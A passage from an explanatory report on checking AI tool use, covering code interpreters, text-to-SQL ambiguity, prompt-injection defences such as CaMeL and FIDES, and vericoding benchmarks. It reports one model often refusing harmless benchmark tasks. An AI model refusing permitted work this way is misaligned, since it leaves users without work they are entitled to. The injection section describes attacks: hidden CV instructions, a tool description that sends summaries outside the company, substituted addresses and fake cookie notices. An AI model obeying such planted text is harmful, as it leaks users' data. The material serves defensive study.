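The formula n² + n + 41 shows why that is risky. Starting from n = 0, its first values are 41, 43 and 47. A program that tests the first forty values finds that all of them are prime, and a model might conclude that the formula always gives primes. But at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The interpreter would have handled all forty cases correctly, and the error would come from the model generalizing from them to all numbers.

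The researchers then read some solutions by hand. For each model, they chose ten that had the right final answer but looked suspicious because the judge had preferred the version without the interpreter, an automatic scorer had flagged a step, and many steps of the reference solution were missing. They found that computation had replaced reasoning in 38 of these 70 solutions (54.3%). Because they picked the solutions most likely to show this pattern, the figure confirms that it exists but doesn't measure how common it is.

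The evidence for a general decline in reasoning is mixed. All seven models skipped more of the reference solution's steps when they had an interpreter, but the average share skipped rose only from 46.2% to 48.8%, and a valid solution by another route also counts as skipping steps. The judge preferred the solutions written with the interpreter for only two models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. These two also gained the most in accuracy and account for more than four-fifths of the average accuracy gain.

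Someone who needs only the number is better off with the interpreter, but someone who wants to reuse the method, or to know that the answer holds in every case, also needs the argument. A one-sentence instruction to treat code results only as helpful hints improved the judge's rating of GPT-4.1's reasoning, but the model's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

### Correct results that models ignore

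Models can also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct tool result. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to find a², where *a* is the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. With u = x², the squared distance is u + (u/2 − 9)², which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16. The model's code returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached through its own reasoning.

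Xu and colleagues used a language model to examine more than 32,000 transcripts from open models trained to use an interpreter. In 40% to 60% of the wrong answers, the model's reasoning contradicted the interpreter's result, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept to its own reasoning. Sometimes the interpreter's result was wrong because the model had written the wrong program. But for each of four models on each of four test sets, the model had ignored a correct result in at least 15% of the errors.

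These were small models, built on Alibaba's Qwen. The rate also varies with the model and the set-up. In Zhang and colleagues' calculator experiment, 16% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors were wrong answers given after a correct last calculation, compared with under 3% for each Qwen model. The models erred far more often by stopping after too few calculations.

Xu and colleagues' remedy uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of code as it writes. If their average is high, the harness prompts the model to accept the result, and otherwise to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The method doesn't compare the code with any requirement, so it isn't a check in the sense of the previous section, and a model can still assign high probabilities to a wrong program.

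GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model that any of these experiments tested with a tool. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the error rates are out of date, but newer models still make the same four decisions. Experiments with database queries cover more recent models.

### Queries that run and answer another question

Companies keep records of customers, orders and payments in tables and retrieve them with queries written in SQL. In a text-to-SQL system, a person asks a question in ordinary words, a model writes the query and the database engine runs it. Researchers usually run both the model's query and a reference query written by a person, and count the model's query as correct if the results match.

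Scores on this measure have risen quickly. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 21.3% of Spider 2.0, a benchmark with large, realistic company databases, according to *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026). *ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems had passed 80% by October 2026.

The scores are less informative than they look, because people also write queries that answer the wrong question. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) audited two benchmarks as they stood in 2025 and found faults in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of the 121 published examples in a version of Spider 2.0. They counted both ambiguous questions and wrong queries as faults.

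One question in the audit asks which schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. Another asks about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf, but the reference query swaps the two numbers and looks up north-western Ukraine. Both queries run without errors. When Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD examples, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first among 16 systems.

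*TAHOE* (2026) divides models' errors in the same way. The database engine rejects a misspelt command, and the model can use the error message to try again. But the engine accepts a query that asks for only the top row when the user wanted to see ties. In the tests reported in *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), models that could correct themselves fixed nearly all the errors that produced a message, apart from queries that ran out of time. They did not fix queries that ran but returned something the user hadn't meant.

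Faults of this kind seem to be most common in filters, the conditions that decide which rows count. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), wrong filters account for 129 of 288 errors of meaning, and wrongly joined tables account for 44. In a case from *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025), a query looks for schools in a city called "Fres" when it should look in Fresno County. No such city exists, but the query is valid, so the database engine returns an empty result instead of an error.

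Queries are easier to get wrong on larger databases. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses artificial company databases of three sizes. Of the queries by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that ran, 87.4% matched the reference result on databases with 10 tables, 74.9% on those with about 50 and 68.7% on those with about 170. On the largest databases, then, nearly a third of the queries that ran returned a different result from the reference with no error message. Mishra and colleagues note that a column called STATUS can appear in seven tables of a real company's database and mean something different in each.

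### Two totals for "active customers"

Suppose the shop has five customers, and its manager asks on 1 December 2026 how much the active ones have spent this year.

| Customer | Status | Last order | Spent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | active | 28 November 2026 | €240 |
| Bruno | active | 3 February 2026 | €60 |
| Chen | active | 12 November 2026 | €120 |
| Dana | active | (none) | €0 |
| Emil | closed | 20 November 2026 | €180 |

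A model could write either of these queries:

```
SELECT SUM(spent) FROM customers WHERE status = 'active';
SELECT SUM(spent) FROM customers WHERE last_order >= '2026-11-01';
```

The query on status adds up the amounts for Ada, Bruno, Chen and Dana, and returns €420. The query on order dates adds up those for Ada, Chen and Emil, who closed his account after his last purchase, and returns €540. Both queries are valid SQL and both totals are exact. A query requiring both conditions would include only Ada and Chen and return €360.

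People use both definitions. Under one set of instructions for models in *SDAM* (2026), "active customers" means those whose status is "active", and the model should make its best guess if a question is unclear. *Estimating defection in subscription-type markets* (2022), a study of a scholarly publisher, had no cancellation dates, so it treated customers as inactive if they had downloaded nothing for a month. That gave 5,141 active and 4,552 inactive customers. The study left out about 590 more who had never downloaded anything, and counting them as inactive would lower the active share from 53% to 50%.

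The same difficulty arises in the shop with Dana, who has never ordered. Her date field is empty, and in SQL a comparison with an empty field is neither true nor false. If the manager asks how many customers last ordered before November, the database counts only Bruno. Adding the three recent customers makes four, but the shop has five, because the query leaves Dana out without producing an error.

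The table doesn't record what the manager meant by "active", so we can't tell from the database which total she wanted. Rerunning the queries returns the same two numbers. A checker could reject one only if somebody had already written the definition into its specification.

### Writing definitions down, and asking

Written definitions help models answer questions about a database. Rumiantsau and Fokeev asked Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 100 questions about a retail database. Given only the database's structure, the models answered between 45.5% and 50.5% correctly. With a short document explaining how the business defined its measures and resolved ambiguous terms, they answered 67.7% to 68.7% correctly. Differences between the models were too small to be statistically significant with or without the document, which suggests that they lacked information more than skill.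 Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells software for maintaining such definitions.

The models got nearly a third of the questions wrong even with the document, and few companies have all their rules in one short text. *EntSQL* (2026) tested models on 1,066 questions whose answers depended on business rules in long company documents, and the best average accuracy was 15.9%. The models did better when given only the relevant passages, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the rule and applying it.

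Software can also enforce definitions. In some products the model picks a measure such as "revenue" from a fixed list instead of writing SQL, and a deterministic tool translates the choice into a query. If no listed measure fits, the tool returns an error instead of a plausible number. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which this design's failures were typically refusals, while those of ordinary text-to-SQL were wrong numbers presented confidently. The design restores some of a calculator's narrow function, but it leaves unlisted questions unanswered, and the model can still pick the wrong measure.

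The model can instead ask the user. Hu, Feng and colleagues tested this with ARCS, a set of 311 tasks based on ambiguous questions about six existing databases. One question is how many GitHub issues "are opened" in 2025, which may or may not include reopened issues. Each task has one intended meaning, and the model can question a simulated user who knows it. A human annotator needed an average of two and a half hours per question to list every reasonable interpretation and write the queries.

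OpenAI's gpt-6-sol wrote a correct query in 74.6% of the tasks when Hu and colleagues supplied the intended meaning, and in 51.8% when it had to find out the meaning itself. The older GPT-5 scored lower with the meaning supplied (67.5%) but higher without it (57.9%, the best of the 23 models). A model that writes better queries evidently doesn't always ask the user better questions.

GPT-5 found every ambiguity in 59% of the tasks, compared with 41% for gpt-6-sol. But in all of the tasks where GPT-5 did so, it also listed at least one spurious ambiguity or interpretation. A real user would have faced needless questions or options, and would have been left with the work of posing the question.

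These designs therefore restore exact execution. The database engine adds up the rows without error and gives the same total again from the same data, and an analyst can read the query to see which customers it includes. The tests in *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) used a read-only setting, which also stops a mistaken query from changing the data. But these safeguards do not ensure that the query asks the right question. If the shop has never decided what "active" means, there is no correct query for the model to find. If it has decided, the model still has to find the definition and apply it, and the database will run the query even if the model gets this wrong.

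## Experiments with action plans that are checked before they run

If an agent has an email account or can make payments, a mistaken plan can do damage before anyone sees it, whereas a mistaken query on a read-only database produces a wrong number. An outsider may also cause the agent's mistake on purpose. Several groups have therefore built agents in which the model writes its tool calls as a program, and ordinary software inspects the program before it runs or checks each call as it happens.

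### Why models obey the data they read

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. Suppose a site builds a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a name. In Meijer's example, the visitor types `; DROP TABLE users; --`. The punctuation ends the site's command, and the database engine then runs the visitor's, which deletes the table of users. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with a blank for the name and sending the visitor's text separately, so the engine can only treat that text as a name.

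Language models have no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that comparing the two attacks misleads developers. A database engine handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system uses a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives the scoring request and the hidden instruction as one stream of text. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

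Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, or add a detector for them. Both make attacks less likely to work, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) therefore calls stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers got past one combination of trained defences every time, and past twelve other defences about as easily.

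The designs in this section assume that an attacker can fool the model. Because the model lacks a separation between commands and data, the designs build one into the software around it. The program serves as the command, and the software treats everything the program later reads as data.

### A plan written before the mail is opened

In Meijer's remedy for the email attack, the model answers the request for a summary with a three-step plan: fetch the mail and store it under a name, pass the stored mail to a summarising tool, and return the summary. An interpreter carries out these steps whatever the mail contains. The summarising tool may be a language model that reads the hostile message, but it cannot send mail.

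Tool descriptions remain a way in. Meijer imagines a mail-fetching tool whose description claims that compliance rules require a copy of every summary to go to an outside address. The model may then add a step that sends one. To catch this, the company writes a data-flow rule, which forbids data from one place (the source) from reaching another (the sink):

- The source is anything the mail-fetching tool returns.
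- The sink is the body of an outgoing email.
- The rule applies if the recipient's address is outside the company.

A static analyser, a tool that examines a program without running it, then traces where each value in the plan goes. The fetched mail goes into the summarising tool, so the summary counts as derived from mail. The summary then goes into the body of an email to an address outside the company. The analyser finds this path from source to sink, and the harness rejects the plan before fetching any mail. The harness would reject the same step if a malicious user had asked for it or the model had added it by mistake.

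Static analysis covers every path the plan could take, whereas a runtime monitor checks only the path it does take and intervenes after earlier steps have had their effects. But the rule covers only the listed channels, which don't include public web pages, so a plan that posted the summary on one would pass.

AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a later talk by Meijer, describes a version in which the model supplies a proof with the plan. In its small Lean example, a plan can read a file, delete a file or return an answer. The policy has no rule that permits deletion, so no proof exists for a plan that deletes a file. A plan that reads a file and reports its length has a short proof, which must hold whatever the file contains. The write-up notes that the proof does not cover confidentiality and would not help if the interpreter secretly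 deleted files while carrying out a read.

### CaMeL and labels that travel with data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, checks each call while the program runs. It can therefore base decisions on values that are not known in advance, such as an address the program has to find.

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request and plans the steps. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but can't call tools. Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but may get the quarantined model to return a different address. The agent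 then follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL tracks where every value came from. Willison explains this with the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. It gets the last email, has the quarantined model find an address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
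2. A custom interpreter runs the first call and attaches labels to the email, recording its source and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. Since the address came from the email, the interpreter marks it as untrusted too.
4. Before sending, the interpreter looks up the policy for the email tool, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

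The attacker may fool the quarantined model completely at step 3, and the policy at step 4 still applies.

A similar system from Microsoft, FIDES, has simple rules for combining labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, treat anything derived from untrusted data as untrusted. For confidentiality, they take the intersection of the permitted readers:

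readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

One policy lets an agent send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. If Ada, Bruno and Chen may read one document, and Bruno, Chen and Dana may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Bruno and Chen. A second policy permits consequential actions, such as payments, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take them.

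### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 everyday tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and workspace on Slack, a team messaging service. Attackers' instructions are hidden in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. The newest measurements of CaMeL come from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents and added an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work. This division left the undefended models' scores almost unchanged. The table compares undefended agents with agents that each run CaMeL.

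| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 scored low partly because it often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like an attack. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without a defense and 84.4% with CaMeL.

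With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL stopped nearly all of a large number of attacks, but the agents completed roughly half as many tasks. With GPT-5.5, it lowered task completion by 13 percentage points and had no attacks to stop, because all 949 failed even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. AgentDojo's attacks are well known, and participants in a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model tested. So for the strongest models, the argument for CaMeL is based on how it works, not on a measured difference in successful attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as keeping "comparable task performance", which in these results is roughly true of only the two newest models.

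Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies, so their results show the effect of the fixed plan alone. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with its policies, using the older GPT-4o. No attacks succeeded, compared with 152 against an undefended agent and 20 against the best competing defence without a guarantee, which hid tools the task seemed not to need. FIDES completed 59% of the office tasks, against 75% for the undefended agent, and 52.5% of the banking tasks, against 98.8%. In a much smaller test, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) had an agent summarise a document and email the summary. A prompt warning the agent not to leak data failed in all five trials. A rule that blocked outgoing mail once both untrusted text and sensitive data had reached the agent prevented leaks in all five, and the agent still completed its harmless task each time.

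The few attacks that got past CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests all exploited the same gap. In their demonstration, a user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetches the applicants from a database in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The orchestrator's program pastes the resulting summary into its message to a second agent, which handles notifications. The second agent treats that whole message as the user's request, so it writes a plan that also emails the data to the attacker, even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules.

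The fix again works like a parameterised query. An agent now sends a fixed instruction, such as "send the recipient the provided content", and passes the content separately as data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. With this fix, no attack succeeded with any of the five models, though GPT-5.5's task completion fell further, to 66.0%.

### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

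Most of the lost tasks failed because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 tasks that all have this difficulty. For example, a shop's checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the agent has to follow that instruction to finish the purchase. With four models, CaMeL let no attack through but completed no task. GPT-4o without a defence completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded.

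The zero follows almost directly from the choice of tasks, since a plan fixed in advance cannot contain a step that nobody foresaw. Its importance depends on how common such tasks are. Li and colleagues count only 6 among AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and argue that the benchmark therefore makes designs like CaMeL look better than they are. The percentages Costa and colleagues report imply about 20, mostly in banking and Slack, but these include tasks such as "if an email asks for a meeting, create one", which a plan can handle with a condition written in advance.

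Designers have tried several ways around the problem. FIDES can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and show the planner only the answer. An attacker may flip the answer, but one bit is too small to hold an instruction. A choice among eight options would carry three bits, which is still very little. FIDES can also let the planner read the untrusted text itself, after which FIDES blocks consequential actions.

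Other defences let a model judge whether a change of plan is legitimate. One of them, DRIFT, completed 30% of Li and colleagues' tasks with GPT-4o and let through 0.8% of the attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55% and let through 9%. Neither gives a guarantee. The models in these comparisons are old, but the results show clearly enough that attackers can do more through the text an agent reads when the agent has more freedom to respond to it.

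Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested the least promising case, agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes a program that covers the situations it can foresee, and at each point a second model looks at the screen and reports which situation applies. These plans averaged about 40 branches and 213 lines of code, compared with 4 branches and 52 lines for AgentDojo. Of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defense, the design solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% when success with any of five plans counted. Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks depend less on surprises than people assume, and expect better planners to close more of the gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found smaller losses with stronger models, though a stronger model did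 not always lose less.

### Text that misleads without breaking a rule

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding steps, but some of its steps still use text the attacker wrote. Costa and colleagues give the example of a plan that summarises three emails and posts the summary on Slack. One email contains an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary. If the model complies, the agent posts an empty summary, even though it has called the right tools in the right order and leaked nothing.

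If the plan in the refund example has the quarantined model read the order number from a customer's message, a customer can write someone else's order number. The plan will then refund the wrong order to the card used for it, without breaking the rules for the amount, the card or the deadline. To prevent this, the shop would need another rule requiring that the order belong to the person who wrote the message.

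In one version of the attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Plans for web tasks nearly always include a branch that closes such a notice if one appears. The model that monitors the screen mistakes the advertisement for a notice and gives its position, so the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm, but attacks got past both defenses. Data-flow policies help little here because a click could do anything, depending on what is at that point on the screen, so it is harder to write a clear rule for clicks than for sending email.

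They reply that the attacker can only choose among actions already in the plan. An attacker can steer an agent into a routine cookie branch with one lie, but to misdirect a bank transfer, the attacker would have to predict a much more specific plan and mislead the second model at several points.

A plan can also be wrong without breaking any policy, even when there is no attacker. One task in Costa and colleagues' tests was to change a bank password if any transaction looked suspicious. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, so FIDES hid them from the planner, leaving it only amounts and dates. The planner flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

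### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on web security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully mastered the permission settings of Amazon's cloud service and is nervous about any design that relies on ordinary users to think about such things.

The experiments provide little evidence about how well people would set policies and label data. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies because any choice among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is reasonable for testing whether enforcement works, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. If it forgets to mark a field as untrusted, the interpreter will treat an attacker's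 text in that field as safe.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes some designs in which a language model writes the policy from the user's request. This saves work, but the limits are only as good as the model's judgement of what the task needs. Li and colleagues tested Progent, which adjusts an agent's permissions while the agent works. With the larger sets of tools in their benchmark, Progent gradually blocked almost everything useful, and the agent completed under 7% of the tasks with GPT-4o.

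When a policy blocks an action, the system usually asks the user to approve it. People who see many such requests start to approve them without reading them, which Meijer and CaMeL's designers both consider a weakness. Kolluri and colleagues use this to argue for policies. They object that most tests don't allow the defended agent to ask for approval, yet let the undefended agent act without it. A careful company would make an undefended agent ask before every consequential action, so Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals.

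With OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, a plain agent needed 48 approvals for the tasks it completed. The same agent with labels and policies needed 32, and FIDES needed 19. The policies make an agent more useful when usefulness is measured by the share of tasks it can complete without any approvals. The plain agent could complete 24% of the tasks this way and FIDES 50%. Kolluri and colleagues' own system, PRUDENTIA, reached 59%, because it gives the planner the policies so that the planner can avoid breaking them.

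PRUDENTIA also lets a user endorse a whole text. If an email lists ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This reduces fatigue but makes each decision matter more, because if an attacker has hidden an eleventh chore in the email, the user approves that too. No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

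### Limited authority

Of the seven sources of safety in ordinary software, small authority comes back most directly. An agent with no tool for sending mail can't send mail, whether its model is honest, confused, hijacked or pursuing some aim of its own, so nobody has to find out which. David C recommends that a company start by assuming an attacker can use every tool the agent has, and design the system so that the company could tolerate the result. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

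For the shop, this means that a model reading a customer's message should be able to do no more than the customer could. Suppose the payment service itself refunds only to the original card, once per order, and never more than the price paid minus postage. If 200 headsets like the one in the example are within their 30 days, a hijacked agent could pay out at most 200 × €49, or €9,800, on them. We can calculate this limit without estimating how often attacks succeed, and a daily cap would lower it. The Therac-20's hardware circuits worked on the same principle.

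Companies often enforce such limits with a sandbox, in which the operating system lets a program use only certain files and network addresses. Sandboxes are well understood but coarse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, a hijacked agent can send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. Labels allow a finer limit, because the interpreter can permit email in general and still refuse to send a particular text to a particular recipient. The two work well together, because the sandbox still restricts the program if the interpreter has a fault.

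CaMeL's interpreter has faults. Peters-Gill and colleagues report one that another group found. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an untrusted email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the value stays "no", and the interpreter still treats it as trusted even though the email determined it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes some of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible features make programs hard to analyse, and proposes a simpler, purpose-built language. Such repairs are ordinary software engineering, and they protect the agent whichever model it uses.

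An agent restricted in this way can do less. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by eleven researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". The restrictions make the agent somewhat more like a calculator, which has a narrow function and little authority. The agent may still do its remaining tasks badly. For example, an agent that can only pay €49 to the right card may still refuse to pay a customer who is owed the money.

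## Benchmarks of programs written together with their proofs

Necula and Lee had to write the loop invariants by hand when they attached proofs to small programs in 1996. Such work was so slow that few companies proved their software correct. If models could write the proofs, an agent could supply its program with a proof that covers every input. Researchers test this by giving a model a specification and asking for a program together with a proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, call this task vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes a program without a proof from a plain-language description.

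### A search with its proof

The program below is shortened from an example in *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It is written in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and searches a sorted list `s` for the first position whose value is at least `target`.

```
method Search(s: seq<int>, target: int) returns (r: int)
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i <= j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
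  ensures 0 <= r <= |s|
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < r ==> s[i] < target
  ensures forall i :: r <= i < |s| ==> s[i] >= target
{
  r := 0;
  while r < |s| && s[r] < target
    invariant 0 <= r <= |s|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < r ==> s[i] < target
    decreases |s| - r
  { r := r + 1; }
}
```

For the list 2, 4, 4, 9 and the target 4, the result is 1, because Dafny counts positions from 0. If every value is below the target, the result is the length of the list, written |s|.

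The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The caller must supply a sorted list. Every value before position r is then below the target, and every value from r onwards is at least the target. The `invariant` and `decreases` lines are proof material and have no effect when the program runs, and the rest is ordinary code.

The verifier doesn't run the program. It turns the text into logical formulas and tries to prove four things:

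1. The invariants hold before the first pass. At that point r is 0, and no position comes before 0.
2. Each pass preserves them. The loop continues only if s[r] is below the target, so after r moves up by one, every value before it is still below the target.
3. The loop ends, because |s| − r falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero.
4. When the loop ends, the `ensures` lines are true. Either r has reached the end of the list, or s[r] is at least the target, and then so is every later value because the list is sorted.

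Step 4 fails without the `requires` line. For the list 5, 1 and the target 3, the program would return 0, although the next value, 1, is below 3. Step 4 also fails without the second invariant, even though the code still works, because the verifier can use only what the invariants state about earlier passes. Much of the difficulty of vericoding is in finding these invariants.

### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

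Dafny sends its formulas to a solver called Z3, which works out routine steps automatically. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. Rust's ordinary whole numbers have a maximum size, so a Verus proof must also show that no calculation exceeds it. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author supplies the argument, usually as a series of commands that the software expands into steps for the kernel. The Lean version of the search has to spell out what sorting implies about the later values, which Dafny's solver can work out alone.

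A solver is convenient, but it adds to the code that must be trusted. Zhao and colleagues point out that Z3 is a huge program with a history of bugs, whereas a Lean proof is checked by a small kernel. A solver can also run forever or return "unknown" on a true formula, and the program's author then has to guess which hint is missing.

### Scores in 2025

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on those that passed their quality checks. A model normally had five attempts at a task and received the verifier's error messages after each.

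| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications collected | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
| At least one model succeeded | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |

The Lean percentages leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications, which the researchers scored separately.

People usually quote the figures in the middle row. These are fair for a user willing to pay for nine models and keep whichever proof passes, but they overstate what any one model could do.

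The same applies to a widely quoted rise from 68% to 96% on DafnyBench, an older set of 782 Dafny programs. The code is already written, and the model only fills in proof hints such as the invariants above. Claude 3 Opus scored 68% in June 2024. The 96% again counts every program that at least one model completed, so the comparable figure for 2025 is 89%, from Claude Opus 4.1.

Most vericoding tasks also need fewer than 100 lines of code. To see how much size and structure matter, Zhao and colleagues wrote specifications for 77 textbook algorithms, with the same requirements in Dafny, Verus and Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in each of the other two. The hard cases depend on facts about a whole data structure. In a balanced search tree, for example, it is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement keeps neighbouring items in order, but much harder to prove that inserting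 an item leaves the entire tree balanced.

### Where things stood in late 2026

Models have since solved most of the benchmarks built from separate tasks. *VERINA* (2025) introduced 189 Lean tasks on which the models of the time struggled, especially with the proofs. *VeriSoftBench* (2026) took 500 statements from real Lean projects and reported in February that models had only modest success, doing worse when a proof depended on longer chains of definitions elsewhere in the project. Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that by May its agent Aleph had reached 100% on VERINA and 94% on VeriSoftBench, and that VERINA's creators confirmed the VERINA score.

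The best-documented jump is on *VeriContest* (2026), a set of about a thousand competitive-programming problems in Rust. When it appeared in May, the best model, GPT-5.5, proved 13.95% of the supplied programs correct. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues reported in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) that they had proofs for all 1,007 problems. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in a total of about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

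The two results aren't directly comparable because GPT-5.5 had one attempt in Verus, while Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit and submit up to 40 times. Still, Lean accepted 71% of Opus's proofs at the first submission. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model, proved all of the 50 theorems that had taken Opus longest, even at its lowest effort setting, but Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none of the easier theorems it tried.

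Whole repositories are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 real software projects into Lean tasks with 2,705 specifications in total. To finish a project, an agent has to write all its code and prove every specification. In August the best agent finished 27 of the 43, and every agent tested failed on the same ten. Agents tended to prove each specification separately instead of building general lemmas that later proofs could reuse.

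Agents could choose their own code in these tasks, and Ye and colleagues found that some replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. On harder projects, though, rewriting one part often broke proofs elsewhere. *Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) measured the benefit of choice more directly by having a model write four versions of each of 73 small programs, one for each combination of loops or recursion with arrays or lists. With the best single style, 44 programs were verified, compared with 49 that were verified in at least one style.

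### Proofs for software in use

Benchmarks have reference solutions, and their designers choose tasks of a manageable size. Several groups have also tried models on software that people already wanted to verify.

In February 2026, Zoe Paraskevopoulou had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one stage of CertiRocq, a compiler for Rocq programs, preserves the meaning of the programs it rewrites. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) reports that the proof is about 7,800 lines long and took about 96 hours. She wrote none of it, but told the model what to tackle next and explained the reasoning when it got stuck. The model also had a template, a 5,300-line proof for a related stage that human experts had taken several months to write. Her post *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) mentions a larger effort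 at Microsoft, where researchers used models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms in F\*, another verification language, and produced more than 100,000 lines of proof in a few weeks.

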